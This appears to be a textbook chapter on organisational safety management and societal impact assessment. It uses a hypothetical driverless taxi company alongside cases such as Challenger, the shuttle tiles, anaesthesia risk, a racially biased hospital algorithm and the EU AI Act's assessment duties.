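Waymo says that its crash record builds confidence in the safety case process it uses before each release. The record is good evidence about the taxis but weaker evidence about the process, because good sensors and cautious driving could have produced it without a safety case, and Waymo has no comparable fleet that it released without one.

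## Organising the company that builds the system

The taxi company employs the people who run its tests, write its safety case and decide which doubts to record, and many of them work to a launch date. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Whether a company catches a mistake like that depends on who may object, who has to listen, and how objecting affects a person's career.

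### Five questions to settle in advance

The company should answer these questions before any particular release is at stake, since by then everyone will know which answer delays the launch.

| Question | A possible answer for the taxi company | What may happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each risk? | The head of vehicle engineering answers for missed pedestrians and has a budget to reduce them | The camera team and the software team each assume the other is working on the problem |
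| Who can stop a release? | The head of safety, whom only the chief executive can overrule, in writing | The release manager decides, and his bonus depends on the date |
| Who checks the checkers? | An outside firm audits the safety team every year | The safety team repeats one mistake in every safety case |
| How does bad news travel? | A technician can report straight to the safety team, which must reply within a week | A supervisor who dislikes the message does not pass it on |
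| What do suppliers owe? | The camera maker reports every defect and announces every software change | The company learns of a defect from a crash |

A company can most easily delegate the power to stop an operation when stopping does little harm. On a US aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because the pilot can go round and try again. Stopping a software release also does little harm, because the fleet can keep running the old version. Halting 1,000 taxis in traffic could itself cause crashes, so that decision needs a separate rule.

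The power to stop work also has to exist in practice. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, in *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, that the shuttle's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare past disasters with current AI practice and argue that an organisation must both let people raise concerns and agree beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive. Otherwise people will argue the matter afresh each time, as the deadline gets closer.

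In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell suggests examining how a company handles bad news by following a single warning through the organisation. A reviewer asks who hears of it, who could block it, whether it reaches the person who decides, and how long the response takes. More warnings are not always better, because false alarms cost money and people learn to ignore them. The company has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, which depends on how it weighs a missed warning against a day lost to a false alarm.

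Evidence of a defect can be split between a manufacturer and its supplier. In the United States, Ford warranted its Explorer cars and Firestone warranted their tyres, so the records of tyre blowouts were divided between the two companies. The insurer State Farm detected the first signals in 1998. According to Paté-Cornell, Ford reacted only after about 500 injuries and 150 deaths. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring that even minor problems be reported to the road-safety regulator. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and its supplier address the same difficulty by signing a development interface agreement, which states who does each safety task and what information they exchange.

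### The parts of a safety management system

A safety management system turns such answers into documented roles and procedures. Aviation has the best-known model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, divides the system into four components:

- *Safety policy and objectives.* Senior managers state their aims, name an executive who is accountable for safety, appoint safety staff and prepare an emergency plan.
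- *Safety risk management.* Staff identify hazards, assess the risks and decide on controls. ICAO's *Overview and analysis of SRM methods* (2026) is a guide to methods for this component.
- *Safety assurance.* Staff measure whether the controls work, review changes before they take effect, and improve the system itself.
- *Safety promotion.* The company trains people and tells them what it has learned from incidents.

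Suppose a technician finds loose camera mounts on three taxis. She reports them, as she was trained to do, and a hazard analyst works out that a loose mount could make the camera's distance estimates wrong. The accountable executive pays for stronger bolts. Two months later, the assurance staff check whether mounts still come loose and whether the new bolts have caused other problems.

The company can respond to the mounts in three ways. These correspond to levels of decision that the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Methods of Safety Decision Making* (2011) takes from the safety researcher Andrew Hale and colleagues. The company can tighten the mounts, which returns the taxis to the existing standard. It can add them to the inspection list, which changes the standard. Or it can ask why its procedures for writing inspection lists left out a part that vibrates all day. Companies under pressure tend to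 stop after tightening the mounts, and the same kind of omission then turns up elsewhere.

In the United States, the requirement to have such a system first applied to airlines. The FAA extended it to charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers in 2024.

The system can also produce little but paperwork. Kroll and colleagues warn that records help only when people use them to make decisions, and that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. For the camera mounts, a reviewer could ask to see a decision that changed because of a report. If a company's hazard log has never delayed or changed anything, the company probably keeps it to satisfy auditors.

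### Grades of independence

Safety standards specify how far an assessor must stand from the people whose work he or she assesses. IEC 61508 has three grades, and the required grade rises with the integrity level:

| Integrity level | Minimum independence of the safety assessment |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A different person |
| SIL 2 | A different person, or a different department if the design is new or complex |
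| SIL 3 | A different department, or a different organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | A different organisation |

For an ASIL D function, such as the taxi's braking for pedestrians, ISO 26262 requires the assessor to be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over the release. The assessor can work for the same company if the manager who wants the release does not control the assessor's budget.

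Distance matters for the same reason as with the camera and the radar. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious errors. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If half of the first reviewer's misses come from an assumption that the second shares, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent. Two people from one team, trained on the same earlier project, may share many assumptions.

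But an outsider knows the system less well and depends on the company for information. Kroll and colleagues add that a critic without access, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. They cite experiments in which a group member playing devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not genuine or the others regarded it as a formality. A company may therefore do better to give the role to an engineer who really doubts the design than to whoever is available.

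### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and rubber loses elasticity in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching at the forecast temperature. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when a cautious organisation would have asked the managers to show that it was safe.

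The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision and called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Shuttles had already come back with damaged O-rings, and because the damage had not caused an accident, people gradually came to treat it as acceptable. On this account, nobody had to knowingly break a rule or gamble with the crew's lives, because what counted as acceptable had changed over several years.

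Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, puts more weight on the design. During the Apollo programme, the estimated chance of a fatal accident was so high that managers ended the risk analysis to avoid alarming the public. Without that analysis, NASA accepted a shuttle design whose risk was high and unknown. Before Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, managers put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000 per flight. If they had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000.

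The two explanations are compatible. A manager who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 has a reason to dismiss an engineer's warning about one seal, and an organisation that has stopped calculating it has no way to correct him.

### Drift towards the limit

Rasmussen's general model of how normal work becomes dangerous treats all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the work is more than people will put up with beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and workers save effort to avoid overload, and both pressures push the work towards the unsafe boundary.

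People move there by trial and error. Local conditions vary from day to day, so they keep trying small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. They stick with the changes that save time or money. At the taxi depot, a technician in a hurry might clean only the lenses that look dirty. Nothing goes wrong, her colleagues copy her, and the manager starts to schedule 30 minutes for a job that used to take 40, so a technician who still cleans every lens now makes the taxis late.

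Multiple safeguards make the movement harder to notice. If the radar compensates for a dirty camera, a technician who skips cleaning the lens sees no effect. As at Zeebrugge, the technician also cannot see how much of the safety margin others have already used. Rasmussen concludes that safeguards tend to decay when cost pressure dominates. He cites court reports on four disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, as evidence that such accidents come more from this gradual movement than from a coincidence of independent failures.

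His model also explains why investigators so often blame an operator. Nobody follows every rule, which is why "working to rule" is a form of strike. After an accident, an investigator can almost always find someone who broke a rule, as workers routinely do. Punishing that person does not change the pressures, and a different slip may cause the next accident.

Rasmussen considers three remedies. The company can widen the safety margin, but people tend to use up the extra margin. It can run safety campaigns, which create an opposing pressure but work only while they continue. He prefers the third, which is to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. For the depot, this could mean showing technicians how the camera's range shrinks each week as dirt builds up.

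The model has no units, so a manager cannot use it to measure how close the depot is to the boundary. Many organisations have probably taken similar shortcuts without harm, and some shortcuts are better ways to work. An analyst needs a measurement to distinguish these from dangerous shortcuts.

### From the workshop to the probability of an accident

Paté-Cornell began to provide such measurements after the Challenger accident, when NASA funded her to study parts of the shuttle. She and her student Paul Fischbeck chose the tiles that protect it from heat during re-entry. Their paper *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* divides the surface into zones. For each zone, they assess how likely a tile is to come off, whether its neighbours will follow, whether hot gas will then burn through the aluminium, and whether the equipment underneath is vital.

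They estimated that the tiles would cause the loss of a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, roughly a tenth of the total risk. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the tile risk, so a tile in this critical group carried, on average, about 32 times the risk of a tile outside it. NASA inspected a tenth of the tiles in detail before each flight. Choosing them at random would have covered about 10 per cent of the tile risk, while choosing the same number from the critical group would have covered about 57 per cent.

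The first link in the chain had organisational causes. Some shuttle tiles had bonded poorly but still passed the pull test. Paté-Cornell watched the technicians at work and learned that they earned less than machinists, so experienced people left for other jobs. The technicians were also under pressure to get the shuttle ready. At least one had started spitting in the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later.

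NASA received her report in December 1990 and raised the technicians' pay, and the Kennedy Space Center used her map of critical tiles to plan inspections. But the Johnson Space Center, which set the maintenance procedures, decided that the study did not justify changing them. NASA also had a contractor redo the calculation. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of tiles with weak bonds. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000, although the glue was no better. Two more tiles then came off, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000.

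Kroll and colleagues describe a similar episode at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's own test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, and its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in the model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing at launch. The next day, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of her report because it had lost its own. The report had identified debris from the tank's insulation as a danger to the tiles. It did not predict this accident exactly, because the foam seems to have struck a carbon panel on the wing's edge, and she had generally not examined those panels.

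### Management as a term in the equation

In the tile study, management explained some of the weak bonds but had no place of its own in the sum. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, give it one. SAM stands for system, action and management. The analyst starts with a risk model of the physical system, adds the human actions that affect it, and then asks how training, incentives and procedures change the probability of each action. In its simplest form:

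P(accident under a policy) = sum over all actions of P(action under that policy) × P(accident after that action)

Predicting what people will do is the difficult part. Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three models of how a person forms an intention: by weighing all the options, by weighing them with limited information, or by following a rule. A separate model covers whether the person then carries out the intention correctly.

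The taxi depot can serve as an example. Technicians should inspect each taxi's brakes every month. If they do, the chance of a dangerous brake failure before the next inspection is 10⁻⁵. If they skip the inspection, it is 10⁻³. In normal times they skip 2 per cent of inspections:

0.02 × 10⁻³ + 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

Then the company promises to put more taxis on the road by summer, and the technicians skip 20 per cent:

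0.20 × 10⁻³ + 0.80 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁴

The risk has risen sevenfold with the same brakes and inspection procedure. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would now have about 2.5 dangerous brake failures a year instead of about one every three years. Brakes that never failed after an inspection would reduce the new total by only 4 per cent, whereas returning to the old rate of skipped inspections would reduce it by 86 per cent.

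The depot could also find out quickly. Its records, if kept honestly, would show 200 skipped inspections in a month instead of 20, whereas the first brake failure would take almost five months to appear on average. The size of the increase in risk depends on how likely a failure is after a skipped inspection, and the company may have little data on that. If that chance were 10⁻⁴, the total risk would rise only about two and a half times.

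Schedule pressure can also cause several safety components to fail together, because a technician who skips the brake checks may skip the camera and radar checks in the same week.

### An application in hospitals

Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, applied the same reasoning to operations on healthy patients in modern Western hospitals. They counted death or severe brain damage as an accident. They distinguished ten states an anaesthetist can be in, one of them problem-free, and estimated how often each occurs and how dangerous it is.

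| State of the anaesthetist | Share of operations | Accidents per 100,000 operations | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 53% | 0.7 | 5% |
| Tired | 10% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Experienced but poorly trained | 12% | 13.4 | 23% |
| Trainee without enough supervision | 4% | 49 | 28% |
| Six other states, including drug and alcohol abuse | 21% | 11 | 33% |

The last column and the final row are calculated from their figures. A hospital can use these numbers to compare how many accidents different policies would prevent. Halving the share of unsupervised trainees, for example, would move 2 per cent of operations from the fourth row to the first and prevent about 14 per cent of accidents. Testing all anaesthetists every three years and retraining those who failed would prevent 29 per cent. Shorter shifts would prevent 6 per cent. Random drug tests would prevent 1 per cent, although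 the team had expected drug abuse to matter much more.

The numbers are less certain than they look in the table. Some came from incident reports, but the study's experts thought that anaesthetists reported only about one in ten of most kinds of incident. Much of the rest came from expert opinion. The high figure for trainees relies partly on a judgement that they are ten times as likely as average to put the breathing tube into the gullet, and several other experts did not fully agree. The total of 7 accidents per 100,000 operations matches accident statistics, but many different sets of estimates could add up to it.

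The model also leaves out the pressure to get through the day's operations, except as part of the general background risk. Rasmussen would regard that as a serious omission. The hospital's habits are fixed in the model, but in his account people adapt to each new policy, perhaps by taking on harder cases once they know that a supervisor is two minutes away.

Even rough estimates can show where to spend money on safety. For offshore oil platforms, Paté-Cornell estimated that better design reviews would cost about a hundredth as much as adding enough steel to get the same gain in safety. Even if she was wrong by a factor of ten, the reviews would be cheaper.

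### Warning signs

A reviewer who visits the taxi company for a week can't calculate all this, but can ask for records that tend to show trouble early.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A risk estimate improves although the design has not changed | The shuttle's tiles | Each change of method, with the results before and after |
| Maintenance shrinks to meet a date | USS Scorpion, a submarine lost after the US Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul | Planned and completed inspections for each month |
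| Exceptions pile up | The shuttle, which had more than 3,000 waivers at any time | The number and age of exceptions, and who signed them |
| Experienced people leave safety-critical jobs | The tile technicians | Pay and turnover for each job |
| Daily messages contradict the safety policy | NASA screensavers that counted down to a launch date | Bonuses, targets and internal announcements |
| Objections have no effect | Challenger | The last five objections and the response to each |

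Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report the waivers and the screensavers in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's study of eight spaceflight mishaps, *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, adds incomplete procedures and inadequate inspection requirements to the recurring problems.

All of these examples were chosen partly with hindsight. Lists of warning signs drawn from accidents cannot show how often the same signs appear in companies that never have an accident. The cause of the Scorpion's sinking is also still disputed. A warning sign is therefore a reason to look harder at a particular hazard, but it is a poor basis for predicting an accident.

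### Whether safety management reduces accidents

Safety management systems are widely used, but research on their effects is limited. Robson, Clarke and colleagues reviewed it in *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007). Most results were favourable, but the studies were few, varied and generally weak in method. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against such systems. It is hard to tell whether a system caused an improvement, because companies that adopt one voluntarily may already care more about safety, and those that adopt one after a bad year would probably have improved anyway.

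Researchers have studied culture more often, usually through safety climate, workers' shared view of how seriously their company takes safety. They measure it with questionnaires and compare the scores with injuries. Clarke's meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), combined many such studies and found that a better climate went with fewer accidents. However, the link held across settings only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

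*Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Beus, Payne and colleagues, tested separately whether safety climate predicts later injuries and whether injuries predict later climate. The correlation between climate and later injuries was about −0.24, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. It was slightly stronger in the other direction, at about −0.29. Part of the apparent effect of a good climate may therefore come from workers rating their company lower after seeing people get hurt. A correlation of −0.24 also leaves about 94 per cent of the variation in injuries unexplained. It may still matter to a large employer, since a small reduction in risk across thousands of workers prevents some injuries.

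Injury counts can also mislead. Workers who trust their managers may report more injuries, which makes a good company look worse, and frightened workers may hide theirs.

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), by Neily, Mills and colleagues, has a stronger design. It compared 74 hospitals for US veterans, where staff had learned to brief one another and speak up about problems, with 34 that had not yet had the training. Yearly surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. If deaths in the trained hospitals would otherwise have fallen by the same 7 per cent, the training reduced them by about 12 per cent. However, the study did not assign hospitals to the training at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

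We can learn little about rare disasters from this research. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling rates of ordinary injuries for evidence that its refinery processes were under control. The taxi company could make the same mistake if it judged the danger of a faulty software update by how often technicians cut their hands.

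### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some researchers doubt that good organisation can prevent disasters in certain systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot follow. He called it tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving no time to work out what has happened. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and that extra safeguards make it more complex. He concluded that society should not build such a system if the accident would be catastrophic.

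Another group, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and found four common features. Leaders give safety the same priority as performance. Staff close to the work can act on their own authority within a clear chain of command. The organisation learns from near misses as well as accidents, and it duplicates important equipment and jobs.

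Dulac and colleagues think both sides are wrong. They say Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, and these measures often make a system less complex. Dulac and colleagues also argue that the high-reliability researchers studied fairly simple, loosely coupled systems. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. NASA never had that kind of knowledge or slack. Foam had been coming off the shuttle's tank for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why.

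The argument is hard to settle because researchers have not agreed on how to measure complexity or coupling. If a complex system runs safely for 30 years, a follower of Perrow can say that it will still have an accident, and a critic can say that it was never tightly coupled. Perrow also drew his evidence from accidents, while his critics drew theirs from successes. A fair test would compare similar systems under different management.

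Coupling is nonetheless a useful idea for the taxi company because the company controls some of it. Sending an update to every taxi in one night increases coupling, because a mistake in the update affects the whole fleet at once. Sending it to 50 taxis first gives engineers time to notice a mistake, and keeping the old version ready lets them revert to it. This delays each release by a few weeks, and accepting that delay is an organisational decision.

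### Whether a company can install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against asking how to get a culture, as managers who accept that culture matters often do. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they object to treating culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. In their account, culture grows out of a company's history and its distribution of power. It affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but it does not ensure that those actions happen. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but that helps only if the airline will accept the cost of the cancelled flight. A culture programme will probably change very little if the company leaves its bonuses as they are.

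Advocates of such programmes can point to the surgical training as a partial reply. Hospitals introduced a defined set of practices, and deaths fell by more than they did elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues accept that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people get past hierarchy and fixed roles, but they object to the belief that the course is enough by itself. Another reply, based on the anaesthesia study, is that a hospital doesn't need a theory of culture to require that a supervisor arrive within two minutes and count how often one does.

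Kroll and colleagues' own best example, the error budget, looks rather like a tool. Many large internet companies set a limit on how much each service may fail per month. If a service may be unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes. Once the service has used this up, its developers must stop adding features and work on reliability. Senior managers can override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and leads to a written review. Kroll and colleagues say error budgets work because managers commit to them before any particular launch is at stake.

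The taxi company could do the same with its pedestrian budget, which allows the small fleet about three misses a year. A fourth miss would halt all new features until engineers had explained the misses. A missed pedestrian could be killed, which is far more serious than the annoyance customers feel when a website uses up its budget, so the company would also have to investigate every miss, including those within the budget. It would have to keep to the rule even when a competitor is about to launch, which is when its managers will most want to make an exception.

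## Assessing effects on society beyond the single product

A company can be well organised, keep the risk to pedestrians within its limit and still leave a city worse off. The taxi company's safety case covers one taxi and the pedestrian in front of it. It leaves out which groups of people die, what happens when every taxi makes the same mistake, how other people change their habits, and what the city loses once it relies on the service.

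Engineers verify that they built a system correctly and validate that they built the right one. Kroll and colleagues argue that these checks usually don't show how a complex system will behave in real use, because both depend on the conditions the engineers assumed.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose road traffic in a region of 2 million people kills 100 a year, 40 pedestrians and 60 people in vehicles. Driverless taxis then replace most private cars, and yearly deaths fall to 70. The taxis seldom crash into each other, so only 20 people die in vehicles. But the taxis fail to detect pedestrians in dark clothes more often than human drivers did, and pedestrian deaths rise to 50.

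| Acceptance rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths no higher than before (GAMAB) | 70 against 100 | Pass |
| Total deaths lower than before (positive risk balance) | 70 against 100 | Pass |
| HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, averaged over all residents as pedestrians | 50 in 2 million, or 1 in 40,000 | Pass |
| The same ceiling for the 100,000 people who walk most, if they suffer half the pedestrian deaths | 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000 | Fail |
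| Deaths no higher than before in each group | 50 pedestrians against 40 | Fail |
| ALARP | Depends on what it would cost to protect pedestrians | Undecided |

The people who walk most faced a risk of 1 in 5,000 before the taxis arrived, so the earlier traffic also failed that test.

A regulator could also give each pedestrian death a weight, w, on the grounds that pedestrians gain little from the taxis. The taxis then pass if:

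50w + 20 ≤ 40w + 60

w ≤ 4

Somebody who rejects the taxis on this basis must either count one pedestrian's death as worse than four deaths in vehicles or refuse to trade one group's lives for another's at all, as the test for each group requires. That test would forbid a change that saves 40 people in vehicles but kills ten pedestrians. Almost any change also makes some group worse off if the groups are small enough, so a regulator has to name the groups before seeing the results.

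Counts of deaths can also mislead. If pedestrian deaths rose from 40 to 50 but people walked 50% more because the streets had fewer parked cars, the risk per kilometre walked would have fallen.

The company can also look for a design that keeps the benefit without leaving any group worse off. If driving more slowly after dark prevented 15 of the 50 pedestrian deaths, the taxis would pass the test for each group. A company that reported only the total would have no reason to look for such a design.

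### A health-care algorithm that met its specification

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015.

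The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's costs for the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

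But the hospital wanted to find the people who most needed care, and cost is an imperfect measure of that. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport problems, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for White patients.

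To measure the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital could not do this in practice, because it would have to know in advance how ill everyone was going to be. The researchers therefore also trained three predictors of their own, which give a better idea of what is achievable:

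| What the software predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the software's prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The change also made the software worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

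Doctors had the final say over most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. If the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores had been chosen instead, it would have been 26.9 per cent.

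After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than the White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this target on existing records and were still working on a version for general use in 2019, so the study could not measure whether any patient got better care as a result.

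### One design used everywhere

A hospital that noticed this problem might not have escaped it by changing supplier, because products across the industry usually predicted cost. The industry estimated that its products scored about 200 million Americans a year.

When every company uses the same design, the people it fails have no alternative. Suppose three taxi companies each use software that fails to recognise 1 passenger in 20, such as somebody in an unusual wheelchair. If the three programs make independent mistakes, 1 person in 8,000 cannot get a taxi from any of the companies. If all three companies buy the same program, 1 person in 20 cannot. Each company's error rate is the same in both cases, so no company would see the difference in its tests.

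Identical systems can also react identically to the same event. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stopped in the road in many places at once. Stopping is sensible for one taxi that cannot interpret a junction, but dozens stopping together can block the streets that ambulances need.

Companies may also rely too much on a design's record elsewhere. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways, and Boeing had not told the pilots.

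With a shared design, engineers can correct a mistake once and fix it in every taxi, and a larger fleet reveals rare faults sooner. The city has to weigh these advantages against the chance that one mistake stops all its taxis at the same time.

### How people adapt and come to depend on a system

Rasmussen used anti-lock brakes as an example of people cancelling out a safety improvement. A trial in Munich in the 1980s tested this with a taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes. Over three years, those taxis had about as many accidents as the rest. Observers who did not know which taxis had anti-lock brakes found that the drivers of those taxis turned more sharply and left themselves less distance to see ahead.

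Pedestrians could adapt to driverless taxis too. Once they learn that the taxis always stop, some will step out in front of them without waiting. The pedestrian budget assumed 0.1 conflicts an hour. If that figure tripled while the taxis performed exactly as before, the death rate would be:

0.3 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Pedestrian deaths alone would then exceed the limit for the whole taxi. A test track cannot reveal this because the habit takes months to form. The company could look for it by counting conflicts on the same streets every month.

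Dependence on a system takes time to develop. People stop practising a skill or maintaining an alternative, and nobody notices the loss while the system works. Researchers in Poland found a possible example among doctors who used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in about 28 per cent of examinations before they started using AI, and in about 22 per cent of the examinations they later did without it. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

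In the city with the taxi fleet, the council might close its night buses because so few people use them. If a software fault then halted the fleet for a week, nurses could not get to their night shifts. The company's hazard analysis treats a stopped taxi as safe, which is correct for a single taxi but not for the whole fleet.

Dependence also weakens regulation. A regulator can suspend 1,000 taxis and cause some inconvenience, but may not dare to suspend 100,000 if residents have no other way to get to work. The council could keep some night buses running, or license two companies with different software. Both options cost money every year and may appear wasteful while the fleet is running.

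### An impact assessment, step by step

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may affect and how, ideally done early enough to change the plan. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), numbered 42005, gives guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, from the law firm CMS, summarises the recommendations and describes 42005 as a process standard that does not require certification. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to carry out a narrower version, the fundamental rights impact assessment. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article. The taxi company could combine the two assessments as follows.

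**Scope.** Under Article 27, an organisation describes the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it. ISO/IEC 42005 also covers unintended uses and the place where the system will operate. If the company describes only one taxi on one journey, it will miss the late ambulances from the earlier example, so it should describe the largest fleet it plans to run and what the taxis do between passengers.

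Article 27 requires a list of the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect. ISO/IEC 42005 separates those directly affected from other interested parties. For the taxis, the list would include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, bus passengers who may lose their route, and patients waiting for an ambulance. It should also include people who cannot book a taxi because they have no smartphone.

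According to CMS, the ISO guidance calls for consulting people affected directly and indirectly, including vulnerable groups. A blind pedestrian could tell the company that she listens for engines before crossing, which an engineer might not think of. Article 27 of the AI Act requires six items, none of which is a consultation. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

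The company then estimates how serious each effect is, how likely it is and how many people it reaches. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have a five-phase model that uses scenarios for this, described in ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments*. Canada uses a scored questionnaire for federal projects that automate decisions about people. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) counts 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the answers place a project on one of four levels. The lowest level requires only basic documentation, while the highest requires outside peer review and a human who can override the system. Scores make projects easier to compare, but the people who chose the questions have already decided how much each kind of harm counts.

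**Measures.** For each serious effect, the company decides what to change and who approves the result. For example, it might limit the number of empty taxis circling the centre. Article 27 requires a description of human oversight and of what will be done if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for much of the work, although it often cannot change the design. In the Obermeyer case, the hospital's human oversight made little difference, and the effective remedy was to change the prediction target, which the manufacturer controlled.

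Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and the organisation must update its assessment when it considers that something in it has changed. CMS lists changes in users, purpose, surroundings and law as reasons to reassess. The company should add specific triggers, such as the fleet doubling in size or the council closing a bus route, because otherwise its managers may never decide that anything important has changed.

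### What EU law requires, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education or credit scoring. Irigoyen and colleagues list the main duties. The provider must manage risk throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and records, and give users the information they need. The system must allow human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system, and the AI system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market.

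The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because, the legislators explained, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the previous dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The duty to report serious incidents starts on the same new dates, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

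Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

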